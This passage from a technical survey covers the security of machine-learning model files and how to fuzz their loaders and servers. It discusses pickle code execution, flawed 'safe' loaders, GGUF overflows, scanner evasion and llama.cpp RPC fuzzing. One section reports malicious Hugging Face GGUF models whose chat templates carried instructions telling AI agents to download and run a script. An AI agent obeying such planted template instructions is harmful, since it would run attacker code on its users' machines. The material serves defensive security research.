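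Keras has a similar feature, the Lambda layer, which can store Python code inside the model. Sources disagree about the safety of TensorFlow's SavedModel format, which stores a graph of TensorFlow operations. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) describes it as inherently safer than pickle because it cannot run arbitrary Python code directly. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the formats that allow arbitrary code execution by design, citing earlier work in which ordinary TensorFlow operations read files and sent network messages while the model ran. The second view is the safer one for users who download models from strangers. Some models also come with separate Python files that run during loading, a practice examined in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026).

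Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loader has by default accepted only pickle files that use a short allow-list of harmless functions and types, enough to rebuild tensors but not most other objects. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% had at least one model that this "weights-only" loader would reject. The developers of flair, a text-processing library, turned the restriction off so that their models would load, which removed the protection for everyone who uses the library.

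### PickleBall

Kellas and colleagues' tool PickleBall writes a separate allow-list for each library. It rests on the idea that a harmless file needs only the functions that rebuild the library's model class, and that most of these can be found in the library's source code. PickleBall builds the list before it sees any model file:

1. It puts the model's class in a queue.
2. It takes a class from the queue. If the class specifies its own rebuilding function, as `Tensor` does above, PickleBall allows files to import and call that function, and adds the types of its arguments to the queue.
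3. Otherwise it allows files to import the class, and adds the class's subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.
4. It repeats this until the queue is empty.

Python variables can hold values of any type, so this analysis sometimes misses a class that a harmless file uses. PickleBall therefore replaces anything not on the list with an inert placeholder, and stops the program only if code tries to use the placeholder. Many files contain leftover training settings that aren't used for making predictions, and these files load normally.

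The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and on 84 malicious files. The table shows how many of the harmless models each loader accepted.

| Library | Harmless models | Weights-only loader | PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Eleven others | 149 | 149 | 149 |
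| Total | 252 | 157 (62.3%) | 201 (79.8%) |

PickleBall's whole advantage over the weights-only loader comes from four libraries whose models that loader always rejected. Even among these, PickleBall accepted fewer than a third of the YOLOv11 image-recognition models. The YOLO failures occurred because the files included the library's prefix in some names but omitted it from others. For example, one file referred to `models.common.Conv`, which the list contained only as `yolov5.models.common.Conv`. PickleBall increased loading time by a median of 1.75%.

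Both loaders blocked all 84 files labelled malicious, while two scanners that look for known dangerous functions missed 9 and 40 of them. Qin, Li and colleagues later inspected one of the 84 files, ran it in a sandbox and found it harmless, so blocking it was a false alarm.

The test does not show how PickleBall would fare against an attacker who knew its lists of permitted functions, which include many that models don't use. Models from one popular library, sentence_transformers, called two functions while loading, and PickleBall allowed 61. Kellas and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could combine permitted functions to do harm. A fuzzer could help answer this by generating pickle files that use only permitted functions and loading them in an isolated environment. Its oracle would have to report unexpected file changes, network connections and new processes, because an attack can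 succeed without causing a crash.

### "Safe" modes

Digregorio and colleagues studied whether model loaders described as secure actually are. They compared five frameworks and five model hubs, then examined the two loaders that were said to restore a complete model securely: Keras's "safe mode" and skops, a library for storing scikit-learn models. Both use JSON instead of pickle to describe the model. They found six flaws, each of which let a file run arbitrary code.

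| Loader | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | The loader accepted functions from outside Keras as layers | Allow only trusted modules |
| Keras | Files could call Keras's own internal functions, including one that turned safe mode off | Accept only objects meant for saving, and block the risky functions |
| Keras | The loader ignored the safe-mode setting for the older HDF5 format | Apply the setting to both formats |
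| skops | The loader checked an object's type but not which of its attributes the file used | Check the type against the real object, and show the attribute to the user |
| skops | The loader checked a function's full name but used only part of it | Require the module that the loader really uses |
| skops | If a file was not a ZIP archive, one feature loaded it as a pickle without warning | Ask the user for permission first |

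JSON cannot contain executable code in the way pickle can, but both loaders were vulnerable because the JSON text determined which Python objects they created and which functions they called. Google's security team told the researchers that it would no longer treat Keras's safe mode as a security boundary, though the Keras developers fixed the HDF5 flaw.

The researchers found all six flaws by reading source code, so the study isn't evidence that a fuzzer would have found them. A fuzzer could look for two of the skops flaws with a simple oracle. Users of skops approve a list of types before loading a file, so the fuzzer could record everything the loader then uses and report anything missing from that list. An even simpler test could catch the HDF5 flaw by saving the same model, with a Lambda layer, in every supported format and checking that safe mode rejects each file.

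Users trusted labels such as "safe mode". In a survey of 53 people who had shared or loaded models, average comfort with loading a stranger's Keras model rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when the code turned safe mode on. The number worried about code execution fell from 44 to 8. These changes were large, though the sample was small and recruited partly through social media.

### Malformed data

A loader for a pure data format can still have dangerous bugs, because it relies on numbers that a stranger chose. Suppose someone changes the shape in the safetensors example from [2, 3] to [2, 300] and leaves the offsets alone. The tensor now needs 2,400 bytes, but the file provides only 24. If the loader reserves space according to the shape but fills it according to the offsets, the remaining 2,376 bytes of the tensor will contain whatever was in that memory before.

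Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, had a flaw of this kind in its GGUF code. According to *Bleeding Llama*, it used a tensor's stated shape without checking that the file held enough data. When the file was too short, Ollama stopped reading early without reporting an error, and a later conversion step copied other contents of the program's memory into the new model. The fix is to compare the stated size with the number of bytes left in the file before reserving memory.

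The check that a tensor fits in the file can wrongly pass because of integer overflow. A tensor of shape (2^32, 2^32) has 2^64 elements, but the largest unsigned 64-bit integer is 2^64 − 1, so the product wraps around to 0. The loader then computes a size of zero bytes, which fits in any file. Loaders therefore have to check every multiplication for overflow.

ONNX files raise the same problem with indices, such as the out-of-range one that TVM accepted in XCheck's tests.

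Fuzzing suits these bugs well. A mutated file can easily contain a wrong length, and AddressSanitizer reports many of the resulting illegal reads. But a fuzzing session that reports nothing is hard to interpret. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, fuzzed GGUF loading for 24 hours with AFL++, a successor of AFL, and two sanitizers. More than 12 million runs, about 140 per second, produced no crashes or sanitizer reports. They also changed tensor dimensions, offsets and other fields in valid files by hand, and the loader rejected every altered file.

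This result suggests that the loader's initial checks work. It is much weaker evidence about the safety of the code that runs after them, because no malformed file got that far. Ibrahim and colleagues limit the result to the versions and mutations they tried. GGUF loaders have had a series of memory bugs, so one day of fuzzing that found none is weak evidence that none remain.

### Data that the loader never reads

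On 26 November 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that five contained malicious GGUF files. People had downloaded them 2,428 times by the next day. The "victims" in the title are downloads, but one person can download a file several times, and nobody knows how many computers were infected.

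Two of the five repositories, both from one account, had a Windows program hidden after the last tensor. It could spy on the user and steal passwords. The model still worked normally because GGUF loaders read only the byte ranges that the tables specify. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out that loading the file did not start the program. The attacker had altered the chat template so that the model began each answer with a command, and the program started only if someone ran that command. The other three repositories had no hidden program, but their templates inserted instructions for AI agents to download and run a script. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November.

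The loader read the right bytes, stayed within its buffers and built the right tensors without crashing, so neither a crash oracle nor a sanitizer would have reported anything. Coverage guidance would not have helped either, because extra bytes at the end of a file don't make the loader execute any new code.

A useful oracle here has to account for every byte in the file. If the weights start at byte 5,000,000 and the last tensor ends 4,000,000,000 bytes later, the file should be 4,005,000,000 bytes long, apart from a little padding. The hidden program was 11.47 megabytes, far too large to be padding. The safetensors loader already rejects any file that its tensors do not fill exactly. A fuzzer can test whether a loader does this by adding bytes to valid files and reporting any that still load. For GGUF, developers would first have to decide that extra bytes are an error, and loaders might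 then reject some harmless files.

Counting bytes would have caught two of the five repositories. In the other three, the loader read the malicious template and used it as the format specifies. Detecting those requires a person or program to examine what the template does.

### Files that two programs read differently

A related problem arises when a scanner and a loader read the same file differently. In an extreme case, the file is a polyglot, meaning it is valid in two formats. Python stops reading a pickle at its stop instruction, while a ZIP reader starts from a directory near the end of the file. A pickle followed by a ZIP archive can therefore be read as either, depending on the program that opens it.

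Changing a file's extension can be enough to defeat a scanner. When Digregorio and colleagues uploaded a malicious pickle to Hugging Face with the extension `.skops`, the hub's pickle scanner reported "not a pickle", although it recognised the same file with the extension `.pkl`. Two other scanners caught the `.skops` version, but no scanner on the hub supported genuine skops files, and the hub labelled two malicious ones "Safe".

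Qin, Li and colleagues tested three scanners on seven unusually packaged files that ML frameworks would load, and none of the scanners could scan any of them. The researchers' tool, DITTO, avoids this problem by letting the framework unpack the file. It intercepts the pickle instructions just before they would run, simulates them without calling any risky function, and uses a language model to judge whether the result looks like an ordinary model being rebuilt. DITTO detected all 92 malicious files in a test and raised false alarms on 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. In an earlier test, PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, raised false alarms on 25.4% of the 697 harmless files it could scan.

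Fuzzing can search for such disagreements. The fuzzer varies a file's extension, packaging and compression, gives the result to both the scanner and the framework's loader, and reports every file in which the loader finds a pickle that the scanner did not examine. The scanner is at fault in these cases because it is supposed to examine whatever the user's program will load, whereas a disagreement between two numerical libraries does not show which one is wrong.

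## Fuzzing the programs that read model files

In the 24-hour GGUF experiment described above, no malformed file got past the loader's first checks. A fuzzer can reach the code that runs after these checks by changing the fields of a format instead of its raw bytes. This method, called structure-aware fuzzing, requires a precise description of the format.

### The layout of a GGUF file

A GGUF file consists of a header, a list of metadata entries, a table describing the tensors, some padding and the weights. The specification, available as Debian's *gguf.md*, sets the order of the fields but not their positions, because names and values vary in length. This complete file of 160 bytes has one metadata entry and one tensor:

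| Bytes | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Magic number, which identifies the format | `GGUF` |
| 4–7 | Version | 3 |
| 8–15 | Number of tensors | 1 |
| 16–23 | Number of metadata entries | 1 |
| 24–31 | Length of the key | 20 |
| 32–51 | Key | `general.architecture` |
| 52–55 | Type of the value | 8 (text) |
| 56–63 | Length of the value | 5 |
| 64–68 | Value | `llama` |
| 69–76 | Length of the tensor's name | 1 |
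| 77 | Name | `w` |
| 78–81 | Number of dimensions | 2 |
| 82–97 | Sizes | 3 and 2 |
| 98–101 | Element type | 0 (32-bit floating point) |
| 102–109 | Offset of the data | 0 |
| 110–127 | Padding | zeros |
| 128–151 | Six numbers of four bytes each | the weights |
| 152–159 | Padding | zeros |

Numbers normally start with their least significant byte. Each metadata value has one of 13 types, numbered 0 to 12. An array starts with the type and number of its elements. Keys can be up to 65,535 bytes long and tensor names up to 64 bytes. Tensors can have up to four dimensions.

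The data section and each tensor in it must start at a multiple of the alignment, which is 32 bytes unless the `general.alignment` metadata entry changes it. The table of tensors ends at byte 109, so the writer adds 18 zeros to reach byte 128. Offsets are measured from the start of the data section, so an offset of 0 means byte 128 of this file.

### Why random changes rarely get far

Mozilla's copy of llama.cpp's loader, on Searchfox, checks a file roughly in this order:

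1. The first four bytes are "GGUF".
2. The version is 2 or 3.
3. Neither count is negative or impossibly large.
4. Each metadata key is new, and its value has a known type.
5. The alignment is a power of two.
6. Each tensor has a new name, at most four dimensions, no negative size and a known element type, and its number of elements is below about 2^63.
7. Each tensor's data starts exactly where the previous tensor's data and padding end.

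The first eight bytes of the file hold the magic number and version. Each byte can change to 255 other values, so there are 2,040 possible one-byte changes, and the loader accepts only the change from version 3 to version 2. Coverage guidance can find the four letters of the magic number without a seed, because the loader compares them one at a time in a loop and libFuzzer counts roughly how often a loop runs.

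Lengths are harder. Suppose a mutation changes one byte, raising the key length from 20 to 21. The loader then reads the value's type from bytes 53–56 instead of 52–55. Those bytes contain 0, 0, 0 and 5, which the loader reads as 83,886,080. The highest valid type is 12, so the loader rejects the file.

A changed letter in the key does less damage. The GGUF parser accepts `general.architecturf` as a key, but llama.cpp then can't find the model's architecture and stops at the next stage.

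Using a real model as the seed causes a different problem. In the earlier example of a file with 5 million bytes of metadata and 4 billion bytes of weights, about 99.9% of random changes would alter a weight. The parser takes the same path whatever the weights are, so runs with these changes test nothing new. Each run may also read 4 gigabytes.

### Seeds and a custom mutator

A tester starts with one tiny valid file for each feature of the format. These seeds might include a file for each value type, one with a four-dimensional tensor, one with an unusual alignment and one with no tensors. The tester should also confirm that the loader accepts every seed.

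The documentation of Crucible, an individual developer's public project for fuzzing model software, shows why. The table of value types in Crucible's *GGUF Format* lists a 16-bit floating-point type as number 4. The specification has no such type, so every later number is too high by one. A generator based on this table would label text as type 9, the number for arrays, and the loader would reject almost any file with text in its metadata. The error may be confined to the documentation, but a mistake like this in a generator could waste a whole fuzzing session.

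libFuzzer allows a tester to replace its byte mutations with a custom mutator. In outline, one for GGUF could look like this:

```python
def mutate(data):
    model = parse(data)           # a list of fields, not bytes
    change_one_field(model)       # a name, type, size or value
    repair(model)                 # recompute counts, lengths, offsets, padding
    if random() < 0.5:
        break_one_rule(model)     # for example, add 1 to an offset
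    return write_as_is(model)     # no further repairs
```

If the mutator changes `llama` to `falcon`, the repair step raises the value's stored length from 5 to 6 and reduces the padding from 18 bytes to 17. The weights still start at byte 128, and the loader accepts the file. Crucible's GGUF library can build a minimal valid file, update the two counts after an edit and add the alignment padding.

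Some repairs require more knowledge of the format. Many GGUF models use quantized weights, which take less space because they have lower precision. One common type stores weights in blocks of 32, so the length of each row must be a multiple of 32. If the mutator switched the example tensor, which has rows of three numbers, to this type without changing its size, the loader would reject it. The repair step has to lengthen the rows and add data to fill them.

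### Breaking one rule at a time

Valid files test how the loader handles correct models, but many bugs appear only when a file is wrong in one place. The mutator should break only one rule per file, as in XCheck.

llama.cpp's own test program, Debian's *test-gguf.cpp*, uses this approach without a fuzzer. It creates 23 kinds of bad file, most of which target one rule. For example, one has repeated keys, another has tensors with five dimensions, and a third lacks the last byte of its data. Six kinds of valid file serve as a control, since a loader that rejected everything would pass the other 23 tests.

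A mutator should also favour values near the limits of a rule. For the number of dimensions, these are 0, 1, 4 and 5. For a 64-bit length, they include 0, the number of bytes left in the file, one more than that, and 2^64 − 1. Random 64-bit numbers are a poor substitute, because only about one in 18 trillion is below a million.

Large values can exhaust the computer's memory before they expose a bug. A 160-byte file can declare a tensor of many gigabytes, and a loader may reserve that memory before it finds that the data is missing. llama.cpp's developers removed one kind of bad file from their tests because loading it could trigger an allocation of more than a terabyte, the sanitizer's default limit.

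The fuzzer needs limits on memory and time. Crucible's *Specialized Harnesses* recommends a limit of 8,192 megabytes for loading whole models. Two of its harnesses also reject any file with more than 10,000 tensors or metadata entries before it reaches the loader. This also saves time, because llama.cpp's loader compares each new key with all earlier ones, which takes about 50 million comparisons for 10,000 keys.

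However, such a limit hides bugs that only large counts trigger. *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities* (Archibald, 2024) reported several of these in early versions of the loader. Crucible's simplest harness doesn't limit the counts, so it can still test for them.

### Continuing past the metadata

The harness determines how much of the loader a fuzzer can test. Crucible has 37 harnesses for seven projects, including llama.cpp, PyTorch and ONNX Runtime. These five are for llama.cpp:

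| Harness | What it runs | Bugs it is meant to find |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Reads the header, metadata and tensor table | Parsing errors |
| Deep | Also reserves memory and reads the weights | Wrong sizes and offsets |
| Model | Loads the file as a model, with the settings of its architecture | Failed assertions, overflows in the settings |
| Tensor size | Runs the size calculation | Integer overflows |
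| Dequantization | Converts quantized weights to ordinary numbers | Arithmetic errors in particular types |

The example file shows the difference between the shallow and deep harnesses. If the mutator changes the tensor's first size from 3 to 5, the tensor has ten elements and needs 40 bytes, or 64 with padding, but the file has only 32 bytes of data. The shallow harness accepts the file because it never reads the weights, while the deep harness reaches the code that must handle the missing data.

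The model harness needs seeds that are more complete. The architecture's name determines which settings and tensors llama.cpp looks for, such as the number of layers and each layer's weights. The 160-byte file names an architecture but contains none of its settings, so llama.cpp stops loading it. A better seed is a complete model with a single, very narrow layer. The tester needs one such seed for each architecture, because every architecture has its own setup code.

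The last two harnesses in the table bypass the file format. They run quickly but, like FlashFuzz's harnesses, can report crashes that earlier checks would prevent. A tester should therefore try to reproduce each crash with a complete file.

### A tensor size that wraps around

An overflow in an invented loader shows why the order of calculations matters. The loader reads a tensor of 32-bit floating-point numbers with sizes `a` and `b`, and accepts fewer than 2^63 elements:

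```c
if (b != 0 && a > INT64_MAX / b) return ERROR;  /* 2^63 or more elements */
uint64_t n    = a * b;                          /* number of elements */
uint64_t size = n * 4;                          /* number of bytes: the bug */
if (size > bytes_left) return ERROR;            /* does it fit in the file? */
```

Suppose the sizes are 2^18 and 2^44 + 1. In exact arithmetic:

```
elements:  2^18 × (2^44 + 1)   =  2^62 + 2^18    below 2^63, so accepted
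bytes:     4 × (2^62 + 2^18)   =  2^64 + 2^20
stored in 64 bits:                2^20 bytes     = 1 MiB
```

The loader calculates that a tensor with more than four quintillion elements fits in 1 MiB. Its first check correctly limits the number of elements but does not limit the number of bytes.

The loader has not yet done anything that a sanitizer normally reports. C allows unsigned numbers to wrap around, so UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer ignores this overflow by default. AddressSanitizer reports an error only if later code relies on the tensor's shape and goes past the end of the 1 MiB buffer. A harness that stops after loading could therefore miss the bug, but an assertion straight after the multiplication exposes it:

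```c
assert(size / 4 == n);      /* 2^18 is not 2^62 + 2^18 */
```

To fix the loader, its developer should divide before multiplying:

```c
if (n > UINT64_MAX / 4) return ERROR;
uint64_t size = n * 4;
```

The division can't overflow. It gives a limit of 2^62 − 1 elements, which this tensor exceeds by 262,145. The earlier check on `a` and `b` works the same way but has to treat zero separately, because it divides by a number from the file.

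llama.cpp had a real overflow in its size calculation, fixed in build b7824 according to OSV's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026), and GitHub's *GHSA-96jg-mvhq-q7q7* suggests a similar division as the repair.

One of llama.cpp's 23 bad files is meant to test this rule. Its tensors have an acceptable number of elements but a size 2% to 4% above 2^64 bytes. However, the file's offsets are those of much smaller tensors, so they are also wrong from the second tensor on. A loader with no check on the byte size would still reject the file because of the offsets, and the test would pass. To test the repair, the developers could check which error the loader reports.

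### Writing a file and reading it back

A loader can also accept a correct file and build the wrong model from it. A round-trip test looks for such errors by creating a random model in memory, writing it to a file, reading the file back and checking that the result equals the original. The tester doesn't need to know what the file should look like.

llama.cpp's test program does this with up to 256 metadata entries and 256 tensors of random types and shapes. It checks that every original entry is in the model it has read, and that every entry it has read was in the original. If the test made only the first comparison, it would miss a reader that invented extra entries. It also compares the tensors' names, types, offsets and contents.

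These tests use only files that llama.cpp's own writer produces. A fuzzer can test a wider range by starting from a mutated file. If the loader accepts the file, the harness writes the model to a new file, reads it back and compares the two models. Comparing the files byte by byte would cause false alarms, since a writer may legitimately change the padding. Crucible's round-trip harness reads a mutated file and writes it out again, but its documentation does not describe a comparison. Without one, the harness can find a crash in the writer but not a lost metadata entry.

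A round-trip test misses any mistake that the reader and the writer share. If both reverse the order of a tensor's sizes, the reversals cancel out and the test passes, but other programs will read the file differently.

### Comparing independent parsers

A differential test gives the same file to two independently written parsers. Duplicate keys in a safetensors header are a good case to try. This header describes the tensor `w` twice:

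```
{"w": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [2, 3], "data_offsets": [0, 24]},
 "w": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [3, 2], "data_offsets": [0, 24]}}
```

The format's documentation on docs.rs forbids duplicate keys but warns that some parsers may not enforce this. Python's standard JSON parser keeps the last entry, so a loader built on it would create a 3 × 2 tensor. A loader whose parser keeps the first would create a 2 × 3 tensor from the same 24 bytes. Either entry fills the data section exactly, so a check for unused bytes would not detect the problem.

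The harness converts each parser's result to a sorted list of tensors, with their names, types, shapes and a hash of their bytes. It reports a file if the lists differ or only one parser accepts it. Random byte changes seldom produce duplicate keys, so the mutator should copy entries and mark the resulting file as invalid. Without that mark, the test would miss the error if both parsers accepted the file and kept the last duplicate.

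GGUF parsers can give different results for the same file even without a bug, because llama.cpp's loader does not follow the specification exactly. The table compares Mozilla's copy of the loader with the specification.

| File | Specification | Loader |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment of 24 | Valid, as a multiple of 8 | Rejects it, as 24 is not a power of two |
| Alignment of 1 | Invalid | Accepts it |
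| True-or-false value stored as 2 | Invalid | Reads it as true |
| Array of arrays | Valid | Rejects it |
| Key with capital letters | Invalid | Accepts it |

A parser that followed the specification strictly would behave differently from llama.cpp in all five cases. A tester has to filter out such known differences, or the unexpected ones will be hard to find. Some known differences are still worth reporting, since a file that one program accepts and another rejects causes trouble for users even if the file is harmless.

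Apple's MLX framework uses a separate library for GGUF, so it is a better program to compare with llama.cpp than one that copied llama.cpp's loader. But independent programmers can make similar mistakes. According to a proposed fix on GitHub, Candle, a machine-learning framework written in Rust, also multiplied a tensor's dimensions without checking for overflow.

### ONNX and generators written by language models

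ONNX files use Protocol Buffers (protobuf), a general encoding for structured data. A schema lists the fields of each message and their types. A general-purpose mutator can use the schema to change any field and encode the message again. The encoder calculates the lengths, so the tester avoids much of the repair work that GGUF requires.

The schema does not specify how its fields relate. An ONNX tensor can have a list of sizes, an element type and a string of raw bytes. A 2 × 3 tensor of 32-bit numbers needs 24 bytes, but a message with only 20 is still valid protobuf. An operator refers to its inputs by name, and the schema does not require those names to exist. Random names would make nearly every graph fail as soon as the program tried to connect its operators. The tester therefore has to add rules for names, shapes and data sizes, or start from graphs built by a tool such as NNSmith.

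Crucible's ONNX harness passes each file to ONNX Runtime, which decodes it, builds the graph and optimises it. The developer calls the harness experimental and notes that ONNX Runtime already undergoes extensive internal fuzzing.

A language model can write a generator for a format that has no schema. *FuzzPilot* (2026) describes an earlier tool, G²FUZZ, that uses a language model to write a Python generator only when the fuzzer stops finding new coverage. The generator produces a batch of files, and AFL++ mutates them at its normal speed. G²FUZZ achieved higher coverage and found more bugs than AFL++ and two other tools on 34 binary formats. Generators for such formats can be short because they can call Python libraries for tasks such as creating an image file.

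A library normally writes correct model files, so AFL++ has to introduce errors by changing bytes, and in GGUF many of those changes will fail at the first checks. Asking the language model for files that break a particular rule would help more. *FuzzPilot* also warns that generated code might open network connections, change files or never finish, so it should run in a sandbox. Its own approach, designed for structured text, avoids running generated code by having the language model supply a data structure, which the tool checks against a schema.

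In *SDLLMFuzz*, Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also use a language model to write the seeds, and they give it information about earlier crashes. They report that the seeds contributed more than the crash information. Their targets included XML, image and audio libraries, so the results are only indirect evidence about programs that read model files.

### What public fuzzers have found

The largest set of results comes from general-purpose fuzzers, which are not designed for model formats. *CAROL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduler that divides computing time among six of them, including AFL++. The fuzzers share their inputs, and the scheduler uses 15 signals, such as the time since a fuzzer last made progress, to predict which one to run next. The researchers tested it on five programs, three of which run neural networks, often on phones and other small devices.

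| Program | Defects | Plain crashes | Memory corruption or data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNN | 62 | 33 | 29 |
| Arm NN | 42 | 31 | 11 |
| ncnn | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All 105 defects crashed an ordinary build, without sanitizers, in five out of five runs, which is good evidence that the crashes are real. The number of separate bugs is less certain because Liu and colleagues counted crashes on different lines of code as separate defects. Four of the MNN defects are in one function that converts ONNX tensors, on lines 333, 342, 358 and 412, and a single missing check might explain all four. When the paper appeared in September 2026, developers had not fixed any of the defects.

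Many of the MNN crashes occurred well after parsing, in code that calculates shapes, prepares convolutions or multiplies matrices. The ncnn crash was a division by zero while the program loaded the settings of an attention layer. A harness that stopped after decoding the file would have missed these crashes.

These results suggest that a fuzzer does not need structure-aware mutation to find bugs in a loader that does few checks. In the 24-hour GGUF experiment, a general-purpose fuzzer found no bugs, perhaps partly because that loader's checks are stricter. The comparison is rough, since the programs, harnesses and running times differed. Liu and colleagues also didn't try other schedulers on these programs, so the number of defects is not evidence that their scheduler was better.

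Crucible has fewer confirmed results, but they are better established. It lists three flaws in stable-diffusion.cpp, an image-generation program, and a single change fixed all three in April 2026.

| Cause | Repair |
|---|---|
| Invalid JSON in a safetensors header raised an exception that nothing caught | Turn the exception off so that the existing error check works |
| A tensor's stated size did not match its data, and an assertion stopped the program | Return an error and reject the file |
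| The GGUF reader reserved as much memory for a key as the file asked for | Limit keys to 1 MiB |

All three crash the program. The second shows that an assertion suitable for a test can be a flaw in a released program, which should respond to a bad file with an error message instead of crashing.

The fix is strong evidence that the three flaws were real, but only weak evidence that structure-aware mutation finds flaws better than ordinary byte changes do. Crucible's developer published no comparison of the two methods, and ordinary byte changes can easily produce the invalid JSON that triggers the first flaw. The harness for this program now catches exceptions by default, so it would miss the first flaw unless the tester turned on strict mode.

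Crucible has another harness that uses an old version of llama.cpp with a known bug, to check that the fuzzer can find it again. This is a sensible test for any fuzzer that finds no bugs, since one that misses a known bug may well miss new ones. However, this harness has no version with the structure-aware mutator, so it tests only ordinary byte mutations.

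## Fuzzing network protocols and model servers

A server receives messages one after another, whereas a loader receives a whole model file at once. Earlier messages create state, such as reserved memory, that later ones depend on, so the same message can be valid at one moment and invalid at the next. If several clients use the server at once, the timing of their messages can matter too. A fuzzer for a server therefore has to generate sequences of messages and, for some bugs, choose when to send each one.

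### The llama.cpp protocol

To run part of a model on another machine through llama.cpp's RPC backend, a client reserves memory on the server, copies tensors into it and sends a graph of operations to carry out. These are the main messages:

| Message | What the client sends | What the server has to check |
|---|---|---|
| `HELLO` | A request for the protocol version | Nothing |
| `ALLOC_BUFFER` | A size | That it can reserve this much memory |
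| `BUFFER_GET_BASE` | A buffer's handle | That the buffer exists |
| `SET_TENSOR` | A tensor description and data | That the buffer exists and the data fit |
| `GRAPH_COMPUTE` | Descriptions of tensors and operations | Every buffer, address, type and operation |
| `GET_TENSOR` | A tensor description and a range to read | That the range lies inside the buffer |
| `FREE_BUFFER` | A buffer's handle | That the buffer exists |

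A handle is a 64-bit number that the server returns when it reserves a buffer. Each tensor description contains a handle, the address of the data, the element type, and the size and stride of up to four dimensions. A stride is the distance in bytes from one element to the next along a dimension. In a graph, the description also specifies the operation that produces the tensor, along with its settings and input tensors. Rohlf (2025) notes in *Exploring the Security of the GGML RPC Server* that some tensors come from the model file, while others are created only as the model runs.

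The server has to check these fields together. Suppose a client places a 3 × 2 tensor of four-byte numbers at the start of a 64-byte buffer, with strides of 4 and 12 bytes. The last number starts 2 × 4 + 1 × 12 = 20 bytes into the buffer and ends at byte 24, so the tensor fits. If the client changes the second stride to 100, the last number ends at byte 112, outside the buffer, although the address and shape are the same. A server that calculated the tensor's length from its shape alone would miss this.

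The protocol also changes. According to llama.cpp's *Commit Graph*, developers added `HELLO` in April 2025 so that programs could detect incompatibility. Documentation hosted by Mintlify gives the protocol version as 3.6.1. A fuzzer with an outdated message layout would put values in the wrong fields, and the server would reject nearly every message.

### A stateful fuzzer for this protocol

Random bytes have almost no chance of getting past the first reference to a buffer, because with one live buffer, a random 64-bit number has a 1 in 2^64 chance of matching its handle. Replaying the bytes of a recorded session does not help much either, because the server usually assigns different handles after a restart. The fuzzer should store a reference such as "the first buffer" in its corpus instead of a number, and insert the real handle when it sends the message.

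In outline, one run could work like this:

```python
def run(session):
    server = start_server()               # no buffers, empty cache
    live = {}                             # "buffer 1" -> handle, address, size
    for message in session.valid_part:
        reply = server.send(insert_handles(message, live))
        assert reply.ok                   # valid messages must succeed
        update(live, message, reply)
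    bad = break_one_field(insert_handles(session.last_message, live))
    assert server.refuses(bad)            # an error or a closed connection
    assert server.accepts_new_client()
```

The fuzzer generates the session from a grammar that lists each message's fields and the state the message requires. For example, `SET_TENSOR` may appear only after an `ALLOC_BUFFER`, and its tensor must fit in that buffer. The fuzzer keeps a table of live handles, adding one when the server creates a buffer and removing it after `FREE_BUFFER`. If the server reuses a freed handle for a new buffer, the fuzzer must add the handle back to the table to avoid a false alarm.

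The earlier, valid messages bring the server into an interesting state, and the last message breaks one rule. It might refer to a buffer that the client has just freed, or request a read one byte past the end of a live buffer. The fuzzer can also reorder messages. For example, moving `FREE_BUFFER` before `GRAPH_COMPUTE` leaves every message well formed but makes the graph invalid.

Past fixes suggest which fields a fuzzer should corrupt. llama.cpp's *fix(rpc): Improve input validation and error handling* added a check that the element type's number is in range, because an invalid type had triggered an assertion and stopped the server. The server still crashed on two numbers within the range, which belonged to retired types with a block size of zero, because it divided by that size. NewReleases' *github ggml-org/llama.cpp b8464* describes the fix, which rejects such types before the division.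 A good list of illegal values therefore includes retired type numbers as well as numbers that are too large. Operations need similar lists, since Debian's *CVE-2026-78147* records a version of the server that validated neither the operation nor its settings.

Some values that look illegal are valid, such as the buffer handle of 0 that a client sends for graph tensors in its own memory. The server used to skip its bounds checks for these tensors, a serious flaw that NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail* (2026) lists as fixed in build b8492. The first repair rejected a handle of 0, which also made legitimate graphs fail. llama.cpp's *rpc : proper handling of data pointers to CPU buffers* changed the client to send 0 for the data address as well, and the server to check the two fields together. A fuzzer that sent only invalid messages would have missed the first repair's mistake. The assertion on valid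 messages would catch it, provided that the grammar includes graphs with such tensors.

AddressSanitizer can miss an important kind of error here. If two tensors share a buffer and the server writes past the end of the first, the write stays inside one block of reserved memory and looks legal. The fuzzer can keep its own copy of each buffer's expected contents and compare it with the server's after every message. It can then assert that:

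- data written with `SET_TENSOR` come back unchanged from `GET_TENSOR`;
- an operation changes only the tensors it is supposed to write;
- a refused message changes nothing that other clients can read;
- the server releases a client's memory after the client disconnects.

Each run needs a fresh server, or a crash may depend on an unsaved message from hours earlier. Restarting the process is not always enough, because the server can cache large tensors on disk, so the harness should delete this cache or turn it off. The harness also has to handle messages that get no reply. To save time, the developers stopped the client from waiting for one empty response, so an error may become visible only at the next message. Sending a harmless query after each such message makes it easier to tell which message caused the failure.

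### Valid requests that interfere with each other

The fuzzer above deliberately breaks a rule, but model servers can also fail when every request is valid. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source servers for language models, process many users' requests in batches. For each request, the server stores intermediate results in a KV cache to avoid reprocessing the whole text for every new token (a word or part of a word). The cache consists of blocks, which the server reassigns when a request ends. Requests that begin with the same text can share blocks.

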